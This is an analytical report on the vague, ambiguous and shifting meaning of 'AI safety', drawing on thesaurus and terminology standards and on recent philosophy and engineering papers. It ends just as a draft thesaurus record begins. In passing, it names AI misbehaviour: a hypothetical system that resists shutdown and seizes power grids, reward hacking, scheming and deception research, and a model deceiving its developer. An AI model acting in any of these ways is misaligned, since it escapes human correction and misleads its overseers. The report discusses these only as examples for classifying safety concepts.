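# Conceptual vagueness in AI safety vocabulary and its effects on standards and evaluation

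## Unclear terms and the tools for controlling a vocabulary

People who build, test and regulate artificial intelligence use the same few words for what they want an AI system to be: safe, aligned, robust and trustworthy. These words appear in research papers, technical standards, test names and statutes, but their meanings vary among those places and have shifted over time. Librarians and translators dealt with this problem long before AI researchers did. Librarians needed readers to find every document on a subject, whatever its author had called it, and translators needed to know whether two engineers using different words meant the same part. Both professions developed tools for controlling vocabulary that work on any subject.

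The sentence "the model is safe" means different things to different assessors. A safety engineer asks which product the model is part of, what could go wrong there, how likely and how severe each failure would be, and whether anyone has reduced the remaining risk to a tolerable level. A benchmark developer gives the model a fixed set of prompts and uses a scoring rule to count the harmful answers. A regulator may never test the model, and asks whether the company carried out the risk assessment and kept the records that the law requires. All three can do their work properly and still disagree. A model that refuses every harmful request in the benchmark can be a hazard once a hospital connects it to an infusion pump, and a company can file every document on time for a model that fails the other two checks.

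### Four ways for a term to be unclear

A term is vague when it has borderline cases that its meaning does not settle. "Tall" is the standard example. People agree about a man of two metres or one of a metre and a half, but they hesitate at 1.78 m, and measuring him again does not help. Someone has to settle these cases by choosing a cutoff, as a fairground does when it marks a minimum height beside a roller coaster. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary and applies only to that ride.

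Ambiguity is a different fault, in which a term has two or more distinct meanings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, gives the example of "bank", which can mean a lender or the side of a river, in *Information and documentation — Thesauri and interoperability with other vocabularies* (2013). A cutoff cannot separate these meanings, because there are no intermediate cases between them. The remedy is to split the word into two entries with different labels, usually by adding a qualifier. Librarians write "organs (musical instruments)", for example, to distinguish the instruments from parts of the body.

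Other terms are clear but too general for their purpose. "My neighbour keeps a pet" is easy to understand, but someone who has agreed to feed the pet for a week needs to know whether it is a goldfish or a python. The speaker needs to use a narrower term or add the missing details. A well-controlled vocabulary can still contain terms that are too general. Dextre Clarke, in *Thesaurus (for information retrieval)*, describes an indexing language in which each term has only one meaning, and adds that some of those meanings may be very broad.

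Terminological drift is a change, over time or between communities, in what people use a term to mean. Schoolbooks from the 1990s list nine planets. ISO's *Terminology work* (2022) says that a planet in the solar system orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Eight bodies have all three characteristics. A reader who applies the new meaning to the old book gets the count wrong and has no sign of the change, because the word is the same. A dated note on the change fixes that. When the meaning differs between communities, as with "football" in London and in Dallas, readers need a table that matches one community's terms to the other's.

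A term can have more than one of these faults, and fixing one can hide another. Suppose two teams agree that a model must pass 95% of a safety test before release, but one team takes "safety" to mean refusing to help with weapons and the other takes it to mean not insulting users. The threshold reduces the vagueness but leaves the ambiguity, which is now harder to notice because the teams have agreed on a number.

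### What a thesaurus record holds

The librarian's main tool is the thesaurus. Roget's offers a writer many words for one idea, but a thesaurus for information retrieval is a type of controlled vocabulary, a managed list of terms in which each concept has one preferred label and stated relations to other concepts. Retrieval thesauri took their present form in the 1960s, when trained staff indexed documents by hand and other trained staff searched for them. If an indexer wrote "glasshouses" and a searcher looked under "greenhouses", the search would miss the document. In theory, according to Dextre Clarke and Zeng's *From ISO 2788 to ISO 25964*, people can search reliably with words instead of code numbers if everyone is guided to the same term for the same concept and each term stands for only one concept.

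ISO 25964 is the international standard for thesauri. According to NISO's *ISO 25964*, the standard's official website, a working group began in 2008 to merge and overhaul two older standards, one from 1974 for single-language thesauri and one from 1985 for multilingual thesauri. Part 1, ISO's *Information and documentation — Thesauri and interoperability with other vocabularies* (2011), covers how to build a thesaurus. Part 2, from 2013, covers how to match one vocabulary to another.

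The revision of Part 1 is under way but slow. In June 2025, a member of the working group wrote in The Accidental Taxonomist's *A Multilingual Thesaurus Standard* (2025) that it would be published later that year. The information scientists' association ASIS&T approved the draft's technical content in July, according to *ISO/DIS 25964-1, Thesauri and interoperability with other vocabularies* (2025). The draft adds artificial intelligence to the list of uses. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists the final draft as registered for formal approval on January 7, 2026. It had not been published by August 2026, when DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a final draft in *Information and documentation* (2026). The 2011 edition was therefore still current, and the rules below come from it. Work on revising Part 2 began only on August 4, 2026, according to DIN.

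The unit of a thesaurus is the record for one concept. Each line of a record opens with a short tag, and ISO (2011) lists the tags. Here is a complete record from an imaginary thesaurus of gardening:

| Tag | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Preferred term | greenhouses |
| SN | Scope note | Buildings with a transparent roof and walls in which people grow plants. Includes heated and unheated buildings. Excludes covers too low for a person to enter; for these use *cold frames*. |
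| HN | History note | Until 2009 this term also covered cold frames. For older material on cold frames, search here. |
| UF ("used for") | Non-preferred terms | glasshouses; hothouses |
| BT | Broader term | horticultural buildings |
| NT | Narrower terms | alpine houses; palm houses |
| RT | Related terms | cold frames; glazing; market gardening |
| SN, in the record for *cold frames* | Reciprocal scope note | Low transparent covers for plants, too small for a person to enter. For buildings, use *greenhouses*. |

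Indexers attach only the preferred term to documents. The non-preferred terms direct readers to it, so a reader who looks up "hothouses" finds the line "USE greenhouses". The two words are not strict synonyms, because in ordinary speech a hothouse is a heated greenhouse, but the compiler has decided that gardeners searching this collection do not need the distinction. ISO calls such pairs quasi-synonyms and gives "diseases" and "disorders" as an example. A thesaurus for heating engineers would probably make "hothouses" a separate preferred term.

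The scope note is the main tool against ambiguity and vagueness in a thesaurus. ISO (2013) defines it as a note on the semantic boundaries of a concept as used in the vocabulary. It therefore applies only within that thesaurus, and the meaning it fixes need not be the most common one. If the note refers readers to another concept, that concept gets a reciprocal scope note, so that readers find the same boundary at either entry. Without the reciprocal note, an editor could later change the boundary at one entry and leave a gap or overlap that nobody notices.

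A history note remedies drift. In the example, somebody narrowed "greenhouses" in 2009 and nobody re-indexed the old documents, so a search for cold frames would miss everything from before that year. One dated line recording the change fixes this. The line is easy to write at the time of the change, but reconstructing it ten years later takes a lot of research.

Few real records are this full. Dextre Clarke notes that many in-house thesauri include only terms and relations, without the optional extras. The tags BT and NT are also slightly wrong. They should have been BC and NC, because broader and narrower are relations between concepts. The 1974 standard's drafters tried to explain this, but too late, and the misnomers have stuck.

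### Testing the relations between concepts

Most of the rules in a thesaurus concern the lines BT (broader term), NT (narrower term) and RT (related term). A hierarchical relation links a broader concept to a narrower one that is a kind, part or instance of it. ISO (2011) allows this relation only where the scope of the broader concept completely includes that of the narrower one. Both concepts must also belong to the same basic category. "Gold" can go under "metals" because both are materials, but "casting" cannot because it is an action.

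The all-and-some test checks whether one concept is a kind of another. All parrots are birds, by definition and in any context, and some birds are parrots, so "parrots" goes under "birds". But "parrots" does not go under "pets", because only some parrots are pets and some pets are parrots. A librarian with a book on parrots as pets assigns both terms to it. The narrower concept has to be a subset of the broader one, and an overlap is not enough. The American standard uses a similar example with cacti, which *Semantic Relationships used in Controlled Vocabularies* reproduces: some desert plants are cacti, but not all cacti are desert plants.

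As an exception, ISO allows a thesaurus devoted to domestic animals to put "parrots" under "pets", because the only parrots it covers are pets. But ISO urges caution, especially where records from different systems may mix. When vocabularies have to work together, the relations between terms should be acceptable to everyone. Similarly, a company's staff can file one term under another in a private glossary because of what the company builds, but an arrangement that works well for them may not work for outside readers.

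These links must follow strict rules because software acts on them. Someone who searches for "packaging" and "fruit" also wants results about apples and mangoes, so a system can add all the narrower terms automatically. Librarians call this search explosion. A single bad link in the hierarchy can make a search for pets return field studies of wild macaws.

A term for a part may go under the term for its whole only if the part belongs uniquely to that whole. ISO accepts four main kinds of case: organs and systems of the body (arteries under blood vessels), places (Ottawa under Ontario), disciplines (botany under biology) and social structures such as armies and their battalions. Wheels do not go under bicycles, because wheelbarrows have them too, and a search for bicycles and everything listed under them would return every wheel in the collection. Bowstrings may go under bows because nothing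 else has them. For complex machines, ISO recommends a separate heading such as "engine components" with the parts beneath it.

Instances are easier to place. The Alps are an individual mountain region with a proper name, not a kind or part of one, so they go under the class "mountain regions". A concept can also have more than one correct parent. An organ is both a keyboard instrument and a wind instrument, so a thesaurus that allows several parents lists it under both.

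Concepts that fail these tests but are still closely connected get an associative relation, which links them without treating either as part of the other. "Greenhouses" and "market gardening" are a building and an activity, so no hierarchy can join them, but a reader interested in one may well want the other. The connection can be of any kind. ISO's *Terminology work* (2009), for example, links the computer mouse to the mouse pad as tool and accessory, to clicking as tool and activity, and to the on-screen pointer as controller and thing controlled. A thesaurus gives all of these the same tag, RT, which records that two concepts are related but not how. ISO considers the tag too imprecise for a machine to draw inferences from, but it lets an editor record a strong connection between two contested terms without first having to settle which contains the other.

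### Facet analysis

A hierarchy arranges narrower concepts under broader ones. Many subjects do not fit into a hierarchy because they have several aspects. For example, a report on heating tomato greenhouses in the Netherlands concerns a building, a crop, a process and a country, and there is no good reason to file it under one of these rather than another.

S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician who became a librarian in Madras, based a classification scheme on this observation and published it in 1933. The major schemes of the time mostly listed complete subjects, each with its own number, and an editor had to add any new combination. Ranganathan listed simple elements and let librarians join them with a colon, which gave the Colon Classification its name. He sorted the elements into five categories: personality (roughly, what the subject is about), matter, energy (processes and actions),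 space and time.

The general method is facet analysis, which splits a subject into independent aspects, called facets, each with its own set of possible values. ISO suggests objects, materials, agents, actions, places and times as top-level categories. Digging, writing and cooking could go in an actions facet, and Paris and the Alps in a places facet. Within a facet, an editor divides a concept by one attribute at a time. Dividing people by age group, for example, gives children, youths and adults. Adding "nurses" to that list would introduce a second attribute, occupation, and make the categories overlap, since a nurse is also an adult.

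This method greatly reduces the number of entries needed. Suppose the gardening library needs 5 types of building, 20 crops, 3 heating regimes and 50 countries. The four lists contain 78 entries in total, which combine into 5 × 20 × 3 × 50 = 15,000 distinct subjects. The Universal Decimal Classification, which many libraries use, works partly this way. Its number for teaching mathematics in primary schools, 373.3.016:51, joins the codes for primary school, curriculum and mathematics, so no editor had to think of the combination in advance.

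The method also helps with unclear terms by showing what a statement leaves out. "Greenhouses lose money" leaves the facets for crop, heating and country blank, so two growers can argue over whether it is true while one is thinking of winter tomatoes in Norway and the other of cut flowers in Kenya. The claim is too general, rather than vague or ambiguous, and the facets show which details would make it specific.

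### Matching one vocabulary to another

Communities that have diverged seldom give up their own terms. In Part 2, ISO lets each community keep its vocabulary and uses mappings to record how the concepts correspond. These mappings come in different grades.

A mapping is exact when people can swap the two concepts in every use they can foresee, as with "mad cow disease" and "bovine spongiform encephalopathy". It is inexact when the scopes only overlap, or when the concepts match in some contexts but not others, as with lawns and turf or horticulture and gardening. ISO treats a third case, partial equivalence, in which one concept is slightly broader than the other, as with monarchs and kings. There is no single right way to record a partial match, and ISO concedes that the choice is difficult and "rather subjective". The editor can mark kings as narrower than monarchs, call the two inexact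 equivalents, or look for another concept that completes the match, as in mapping "aircraft" to "aeroplanes" plus "helicopters", although that combination omits balloons.

Two vocabularies can use the same label for different concepts. In one of ISO's examples, a thesaurus and a classification scheme both contain the word "astronomy". The thesaurus keeps astrophysics as a separate, related term, while the classification scheme includes it under "astronomy". The match is inexact, but readers can discover this only by checking the surrounding entries. They can easily miss such a mismatch when several committees have each defined the same common English word for themselves, because the identical spelling gives them no reason to check.

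ISO also describes how each grade of mapping affects search results. Replacing "streets" with "roads" in a search brings in some country lanes, while replacing "roads" with "streets" leaves out whole categories of road. Exact matches can be substituted in either direction without harming the results. People can also chain them safely, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. When two inexact matches are chained, the quality of the result is, in ISO's word, "unpredictable". For example, potted plants are nearly house plants, and house plants are nearly indoor decoration, so two reasonable steps lead from a geranium on the patio to a picture frame. A definition runs the same risk when committees borrow it from one another and adjust it slightly each time.

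Linking every vocabulary directly to every other takes n(n − 1) sets of mappings, counting each direction separately, so four vocabularies need 12 and ten need 90. If one vocabulary is central and the others map only to and from it, the count falls to 2(n − 1), which is 6 for four vocabularies and 18 for ten. But the central vocabulary has to contain every concept that any of the others uses, and somebody has to build and maintain it.

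### Definitions and the substitution test

A thesaurus helps people find documents but usually does not define its terms. A scope note can include hothouses and exclude cold frames without stating what a greenhouse is. That is enough for a searcher, but lawyers and engineers need terminology work, a separate discipline with its own standard, ISO 704, now in its fourth edition. ISO's 2022 text states its goal as clarifying and standardising terms "for communication between humans". International AI standards are written under ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which has its own guide to terminology work. Its *Best Practices Guide for IT Vocabulary* stresses that terminology is less about terms than about concepts and definitions. The guide also describes a committee that had to give up the English word "moniker" because some national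 bodies could not translate it acceptably.

The preferred form of definition under ISO 704 names the class immediately above the concept and then adds what distinguishes the concept from its neighbours. An optical mouse, for example, is a "computer mouse in which movement is detected by light sensors". The definition omits colour because, although every mouse has one, it makes no difference to the concept. Similarly, the fact that penguins live in the far south belongs in an encyclopaedia rather than a definition. A definition also may not contain the definition of a second concept, and the terms it relies on should be defined somewhere. Different fields may define the same thing differently. In ISO's example, a chemist defines water by its atoms, a physicist by its behaviour at different temperatures and a biologist by its necessity for life. Each definition is correct in its own field,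 but problems arise when someone uses it in another field without saying which field it comes from.

Terminologists check a definition with the substitution test. They replace the term with its definition in a sentence and see whether the sentence still makes sense and keeps its meaning. ISO's 2009 edition made the test compulsory, and the 2022 edition keeps a clause on it. Other standards bodies have similar rules. The drafting template of oneM2M, a partnership that writes specifications for connected devices, requires that a definition be able to replace the term in context. It also forbids definitions from containing requirements, which stops a committee from presenting an obligation as part of a term's meaning.

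A poor definition of a greenhouse is "building in which people grow plants". Substituting it into "the school put up a greenhouse" gives "the school put up a building in which people grow plants", which reads well enough. But substituting it into "every greenhouse needs shading in July" makes a sensible sentence false, because the definition also covers a windowless warehouse where lettuces grow under lamps. The definition is too broad because it leaves out the transparent roof.

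Substituting a definition for its term also reveals ambiguity. ISO defines "mouse", for computing, as a hand-held device that controls an on-screen pointer. Substituting that definition into "the cat caught the mouse" gives the sentence the wrong meaning. No rewording can make one definition fit both uses, because "mouse" names two concepts. ISO distinguishes them by writing the field in front of each definition.

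The test is nearly useless against vagueness. If a tall person is defined as "a person of considerable height", the phrase can replace "tall person" in any sentence. But the definition doesn't settle whether a man of 1.78 m is tall, because "considerable" is as vague as "tall". A definition can therefore pass the test and satisfy a committee but still allow two inspectors to reach opposite verdicts.

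### What the tools leave open

These tools record decisions about what a word should mean, but people have to make those decisions first. The gardening librarian's scope note excludes cold frames from greenhouses because someone judged that this would serve readers better, not because ISO 25964 required it. Similarly, astronomers adopted the three characteristics of a planet by a vote in 2006, which took Pluto off the list, and ISO only copied them into its standard as an example.

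The tests have the same limit. The all-and-some test works on parrots because everybody already agrees what a parrot is. When two communities disagree about what a term means, whether every X is a Y may be the very thing they dispute, and the test cannot settle it. It does give them a more precise question. "Is every X a Y, in any context?" is harder to evade than "How do X and Y relate?", and a person who answers no has to produce an X that is not a Y. A scope note also cannot show that an evaluation measures the property in its title. That is a matter of construct validity and requires evidence about the evaluation.

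Getting people to comply is also difficult. The library scholar Foskett, whom Dextre Clarke cites, listed seven purposes for a thesaurus. Six involve helping people find things. The seventh is to standardise the use of terms across a field, which Foskett admitted was desirable rather than realistic. The standards for thesauri are guidelines, so users can choose which recommendations to follow, and few thesauri follow them in every detail. Both the international and the American standard define "thesaurus", after long consultation among experts, but people still use the word for subject-heading lists, sets of synonyms and almost any other organised vocabulary. Dextre Clarke puts part of the blame on organisations that give the job to staff with little training, who build whatever is easiest and then call it a "thesaurus", a "classification scheme" or an "ontology", depending on which term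 is fashionable.

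## What safety covers and how its scope has widened

Engineers had a definition of safety long before AI researchers used the word. The current version is in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write safety standards, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The guide defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as anything that could cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a particular context, based on their society's current values.

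ISO/IEC divides the probability of harm into three elements: how often people meet the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and how likely they are to escape or limit the harm. Suppose nurses on a hospital ward ask a chatbot for drug doses 2,000 times a day, the chatbot gives a wrong dose once in 10,000 answers, and the nurses catch 95% of its mistakes. A wrong dose then reaches a patient about once every 100 days. On an understaffed ward where the nurses catch only half, it happens about once every 10 days, although the model is the same. Safety in this sense depends on the model, the staff and the ward, so testing the model alone cannot establish it.

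Assessors must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that is predictable from human behaviour. For example, a tired nurse might ask the chatbot to approve a dose instead of looking one up. The assessors then list the hazards, estimate each risk and reduce any that is intolerable, repeating these steps until no intolerable risk remains. They should first try to design the hazard out, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings, because guards fail and users ignore instructions.

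The definition passes the substitution test because "the ward is safe" still makes sense as "the ward is free from risk which is not tolerable". But it does not settle whether one wrong dose in 100 days is tolerable. The IEC deliberately leaves this open, telling readers in a note to the *safety* entry (2023) of Electropedia, its online vocabulary, to define intolerable risk case by case.

Some accounts of safety don't allow for a tolerable level of risk. A United States definition in a list from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, requires freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, and mentions no acceptable level. A ward with a staircase would not meet this definition, because someone could fall. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, also aims to eliminate losses rather than keep them below some probability.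 It claims safety only under the conditions that the designers foresaw, and acknowledges that nobody can establish safety absolutely.

ISO/IEC advises committees to avoid the word "safe" where they can, because the public tends to hear it as a promise that nothing will go wrong. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". According to a more general entry for *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's vocabulary, the word can change its meaning in compounds, and does so completely in "safety belt" and "functional safety". "AI safety" is also a compound, so the engineering definition is only a starting point for finding out what people mean by it.

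### Four senses of "AI safety"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), which shaped the field's early technical agenda, concerned "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025). In this sense, AI safety is the prevention of accidents, such as a robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases.

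Other researchers use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, above all human extinction. A 2024 study, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini also quote, describes members of the AI safety community as "interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events". A third group uses the word to mean preventing any harm from AI, including discrimination, loss of privacy and deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review for governments, comes close to this third meaning. Its 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026).

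The fourth sense is the narrowest in practice. A chatbot is "safe" in this sense if it does not produce hate speech, sexual content, instructions for making weapons or similar material. Developers build "safety filters" to block such answers, and benchmark developers count how many get through.

The same event can be a safety failure in one sense and irrelevant in another:

| Event | Accident | Catastrophe | Any harm | Chatbot output |
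|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car misreads a snow-covered sign and hits a cyclist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bank's model rejects good applicants from one ethnic group | Yes, if nobody intended it | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot tells a subscriber how to poison a neighbour | No, if the subscriber means to do it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A future system resists shutdown and takes over power grids | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

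A company can make progress on safety in one sense of the word and none in another. Each sense is also vague, because nobody has settled how many deaths make a catastrophe or how rude an answer must be to count as harmful.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that these differences result from a gradual expansion. They take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed in 2016 that concepts to do with harm tend to widen over time. In one of his examples, psychologists in the 1970s used "bullying" to mean aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. The term then expanded vertically, to milder cases such as one-off or unintended acts between equals, and horizontally, to new kinds of case such as shunning, online abuse and adults' behaviour at work.

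Fearnley and Habli measure creep against the definition of safety used in safety engineering: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health here means bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. They choose this definition because many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, industrial standards already use the definition, and safety engineers broadly agree on it. They acknowledge that it is not the only definition in the field.

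They find horizontal creep in two areas. One is systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and lending or propaganda that undermines elections. A discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to assess, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called that year for an "expansive" definition of AI safety. The other is existential risk, in which a superintelligent system escapes control and does irreversible damage. They find vertical creep in mental health, where the threshold for harm has dropped from trauma to anxiety, low mood and dependence on a chatbot. Some researchers now want safety benchmarks to cover users' emotional wellbeing.

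Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the widening of safety's scope to the technology. A nuclear plant's control system followed fixed rules within a closed site, so its possible harms were limited and well understood. A chatbot talks to millions of people about anything, adapts to each one and can influence their moods and opinions.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is progress. A broad concept encourages assessors to look at harms they used to miss, and it pushes developers to specify which harms they mean in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. But the field has split into factions that dispute what safety includes. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Such a broad concept also lets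 companies present general improvements in a model as safety work. Fearnley and Habli ask everyone to state which meaning of safety they are using.

Fearnley and Habli's evidence consists of quotations, which show that the broad uses exist but not how common they are or how fast they spread. Many of the quotations date from the same few years, so they partly reflect different communities using the word differently at the same time, which Fearnley and Habli allow for in a footnote. Existential risk is also an awkward example of widening scope, because human extinction would be an injury to health on any engineer's definition. They reply that existential risk also covers the loss of human autonomy and of the ability to create a worthwhile future, which the baseline does not mention.

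### From existential safety to broad use

How the scope of AI safety has widened depends on the starting definition, and AI researchers did not start from the engineering one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that AI with general, human-like abilities could pose to humanity's existence. In this history, AI safety was first about extinction and later expanded to include ordinary accidents.

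"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" added five problems to the scope of safety that engineers could work on immediately: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well in a way its designers did not want), supervision of work that people cannot easily check, safe exploration during learning, and reliability when conditions differ from those in training. All five apply to a cleaning robot as well as to a superintelligence.

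David Krueger, who has long worked on existential risk and was a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, thinks the term's breadth was partly tactical. By his account, people who feared extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems like stopping driverless cars from crashing. The tactic partly worked. Researchers with no particular interest in extinction began to call themselves AI safety researchers, so the original group promoted "AI existential safety" as a distinct name. Krueger adds that many people now use "AI safety" to mean the existential kind again.

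This is one participant's view, and the motive is harder to confirm than the order of events. The journalist Albergotti (2024) describes a similar order in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. He writes that for most of the preceding decade, a small group used "AI safety" to refer to largely theoretical catastrophes, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in separate fields.

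Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti nearly the opposite. She said that academics and the trust and safety teams of technology companies were the first to work on safe algorithms, that they always took a broad view, and that the British government tried to narrow it in 2023. She may well be right about the work, but Albergotti's report suggests that the people doing it seldom called it "AI safety". Her account may therefore be a history of the problems, while the other is a history of the label.

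Counts of research papers do not show the same widening as the policy documents. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. But the share of them that mentioned harm to people or social groups rose only slightly, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. This is partly because the researchers deliberately defined safety narrowly and had the models file most work on bias under ethics. Work on catastrophic risks was also rare. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), attacks that test a model's defences, and training methods.

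### Defining the field by harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that "AI safety" should include a research project if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They argue that many researchers would agree with this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, but act as if they held a narrower view. One such view, the Catastrophic Conception, is that the field is only or mainly about disasters from future systems. Another, the Engineering Conception, is that work counts only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard identification and risk analysis.

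They judge each candidate concept by whether it explains why the research that everybody already calls AI safety belongs together, and whether adopting it would help to reduce harm from AI.

On the first point, they argue that both rival conceptions leave out too much. The Catastrophic Conception omits research on interpretability and on training models with human feedback, which consists mostly of experiments on existing systems and has no special connection with catastrophe. It also separates problems that share a cause, since a language model can write both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception excludes the question of whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, which is central to the field but not suited to engineering methods. All this work aims to prevent harm. A looser concept would admit projects unconnected with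 harm, leaving nothing to unify the field.

For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, one for each conception. The community with the Safety Conception chooses projects and expert advisers purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two apply the same test to a restricted list, so they will sometimes pass over a better option. A restricted list also encourages gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that already believed in future catastrophe would present it as a step towards preventing one.

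Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad AI safety community would still put work on extinction and other catastrophes first if that work prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it does not. Such work would lose only its automatic priority. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that research on catastrophic and other harms should appear at the same conferences. Their definition leaves out work on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on using AI to improve political life.

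The first half of the argument is more convincing than the second, which assumes most of its conclusion because a community that always picks the best project will do at least as well with a longer list as with a shorter one. Real funders and officials have limited time and misjudge which projects are best, so the thought experiment cannot show whether a broad label helps or hinders them.

### Separate names for separate risks

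Yudkowsky told Albergotti that the projects of keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to lend fairly need different names, because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and people do better to think about them differently. Albergotti agrees. He doubts that anyone would want the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm, to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He also fears that disputes over diversity in AI-generated pictures will make work on bioweapons partisan.

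The example of hate speech and bomb instructions answers part of this, because researchers who work on one harm need to know about others with the same cause. But the example does not show that all harms have a common remedy. Filtering the training text might reduce both hate speech and bomb instructions, but it would not help a rejected loan applicant. The Safety Conception also allows specific terms under the general one, so its supporters can give Yudkowsky his separate term for extinction risk, though they cannot promise that politicians and donors will notice the specific term, which is his main practical objection. Yudkowsky also offers a guess that bias researchers are broadening the word "safety" to end work on extinction.

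### A field and a property

Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer who co-wrote the paper on concept creep, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024). The first six words are the engineering definition of safety from an earlier edition of the international guide, ISO/IEC (1990).

Habli explains what each part requires when the technology is AI. "Use" includes the system's surroundings, such as sensors, staff and staff shortages. "Caused" covers indirect effects, such as when a doctor makes the final decision after receiving an AI system's advice. "Unacceptable" raises the question of who bears the risk and what they get in return, so the people affected, or their representatives, should have a say. "Freedom" is never certain, and developers should state how confident they are and why. All of this is harder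 for general-purpose models, because their developers often avoid specifying a purpose, which assessors need to estimate how likely harm is.

Habli defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, a property that a system has in use, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as a field of research. The substitution test shows that these are definitions of different things, although they seem to compete. "She works in AI safety" makes no sense if "AI safety" means freedom from unacceptable risk, and "The hospital checked the safety of its AI" makes no sense if "safety" means a collection of research projects. Because the term is ambiguous, a vocabulary needs an entry for each meaning.

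They also differ less over breadth than the label "engineering" suggests. Habli wants AI safety to be "both expansive and specific", so that it covers bias and misinformation while keeping the specialist methods engineers have developed for physical and psychological harm. This view differs from the Engineering Conception, which would exclude work that uses other methods. Unlike Habli, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses "safety" only as system safety engineers do, and it argues that the definitions in use among AI researchers may directly contradict the engineering one.

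The definitions still differ over whether there is a threshold for acceptable risk. For Habli, a driverless car that occasionally injures someone can be safe if the people affected accept the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition has no such threshold, so work to make those injuries rarer still counts as safety research.

### Accidents, attacks and misuse

Habli also separates safety from security by intent. Engineers treat unintended harm as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) similarly defines an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals and surroundings, and as secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

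Their example of sending a message shows why the cause matters. Noise on the line can garble the text, so the sender attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the results match. A checksum doesn't stop a forger, who can alter the message and calculate a new one. To catch forgery, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The two problems need different tools even if the damage to the message is identical. Other researchers have begun to use these definitions, for example in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents.

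Some failures involve both safety and security. When a hacker disables a car's brakes and causes a crash, Lin and colleagues describe it as a security failure leading to a safety failure. The reverse also happens, as when attackers exploit a known bias in a model to spread disinformation.

Misuse by a legitimate user is harder to classify as a safety or security problem. Suppose a paying subscriber asks a chatbot for malicious code and gets it on the first attempt. The user intends harm, so this is not a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' definition. But the user has not stolen, corrupted or disabled any part of the system, so it is hardly an attack on the system either. Lin and colleagues assign deliberate misuse to security, yet they also list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" among a chatbot's safety goals. The engineers' category of reasonably foreseeable misuse could bring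 the case under safety, but ISO/IEC's examples are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, not criminals.

Cisco (2025) instead defines security as protecting an AI system from threats, and safety as keeping the system's own behaviour in line with human values and ethics. Under these definitions, the subscriber's malicious code is a safety failure, whatever the subscriber intended.

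*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) distinguishes safety from security by who sets the standard, how much of the system it covers and when the work is finished. Safety work can stop, at least for a while, once the risk from the whole system is low enough for society to tolerate. Security work enforces the system owner's policy, often around a single component, against adversaries who keep adapting. By these criteria, the "frontier safety frameworks" in which AI companies set limits for their own models are mostly about security, because the companies decide what counts as safe enough. A model that deceives its developer without anyone having wanted it to is a safety problem for Lin and colleagues and a security breach for Singhal. Singhal admits that the contrast fits these frameworks better than it fits security in general, since engineers can also apply security to a whole system.

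### A draft record for "AI safety"

The record below is this report's own example of how a thesaurus of AI research could handle the term. No standards body has adopted it.

| Tag | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Preferred term | AI safety |
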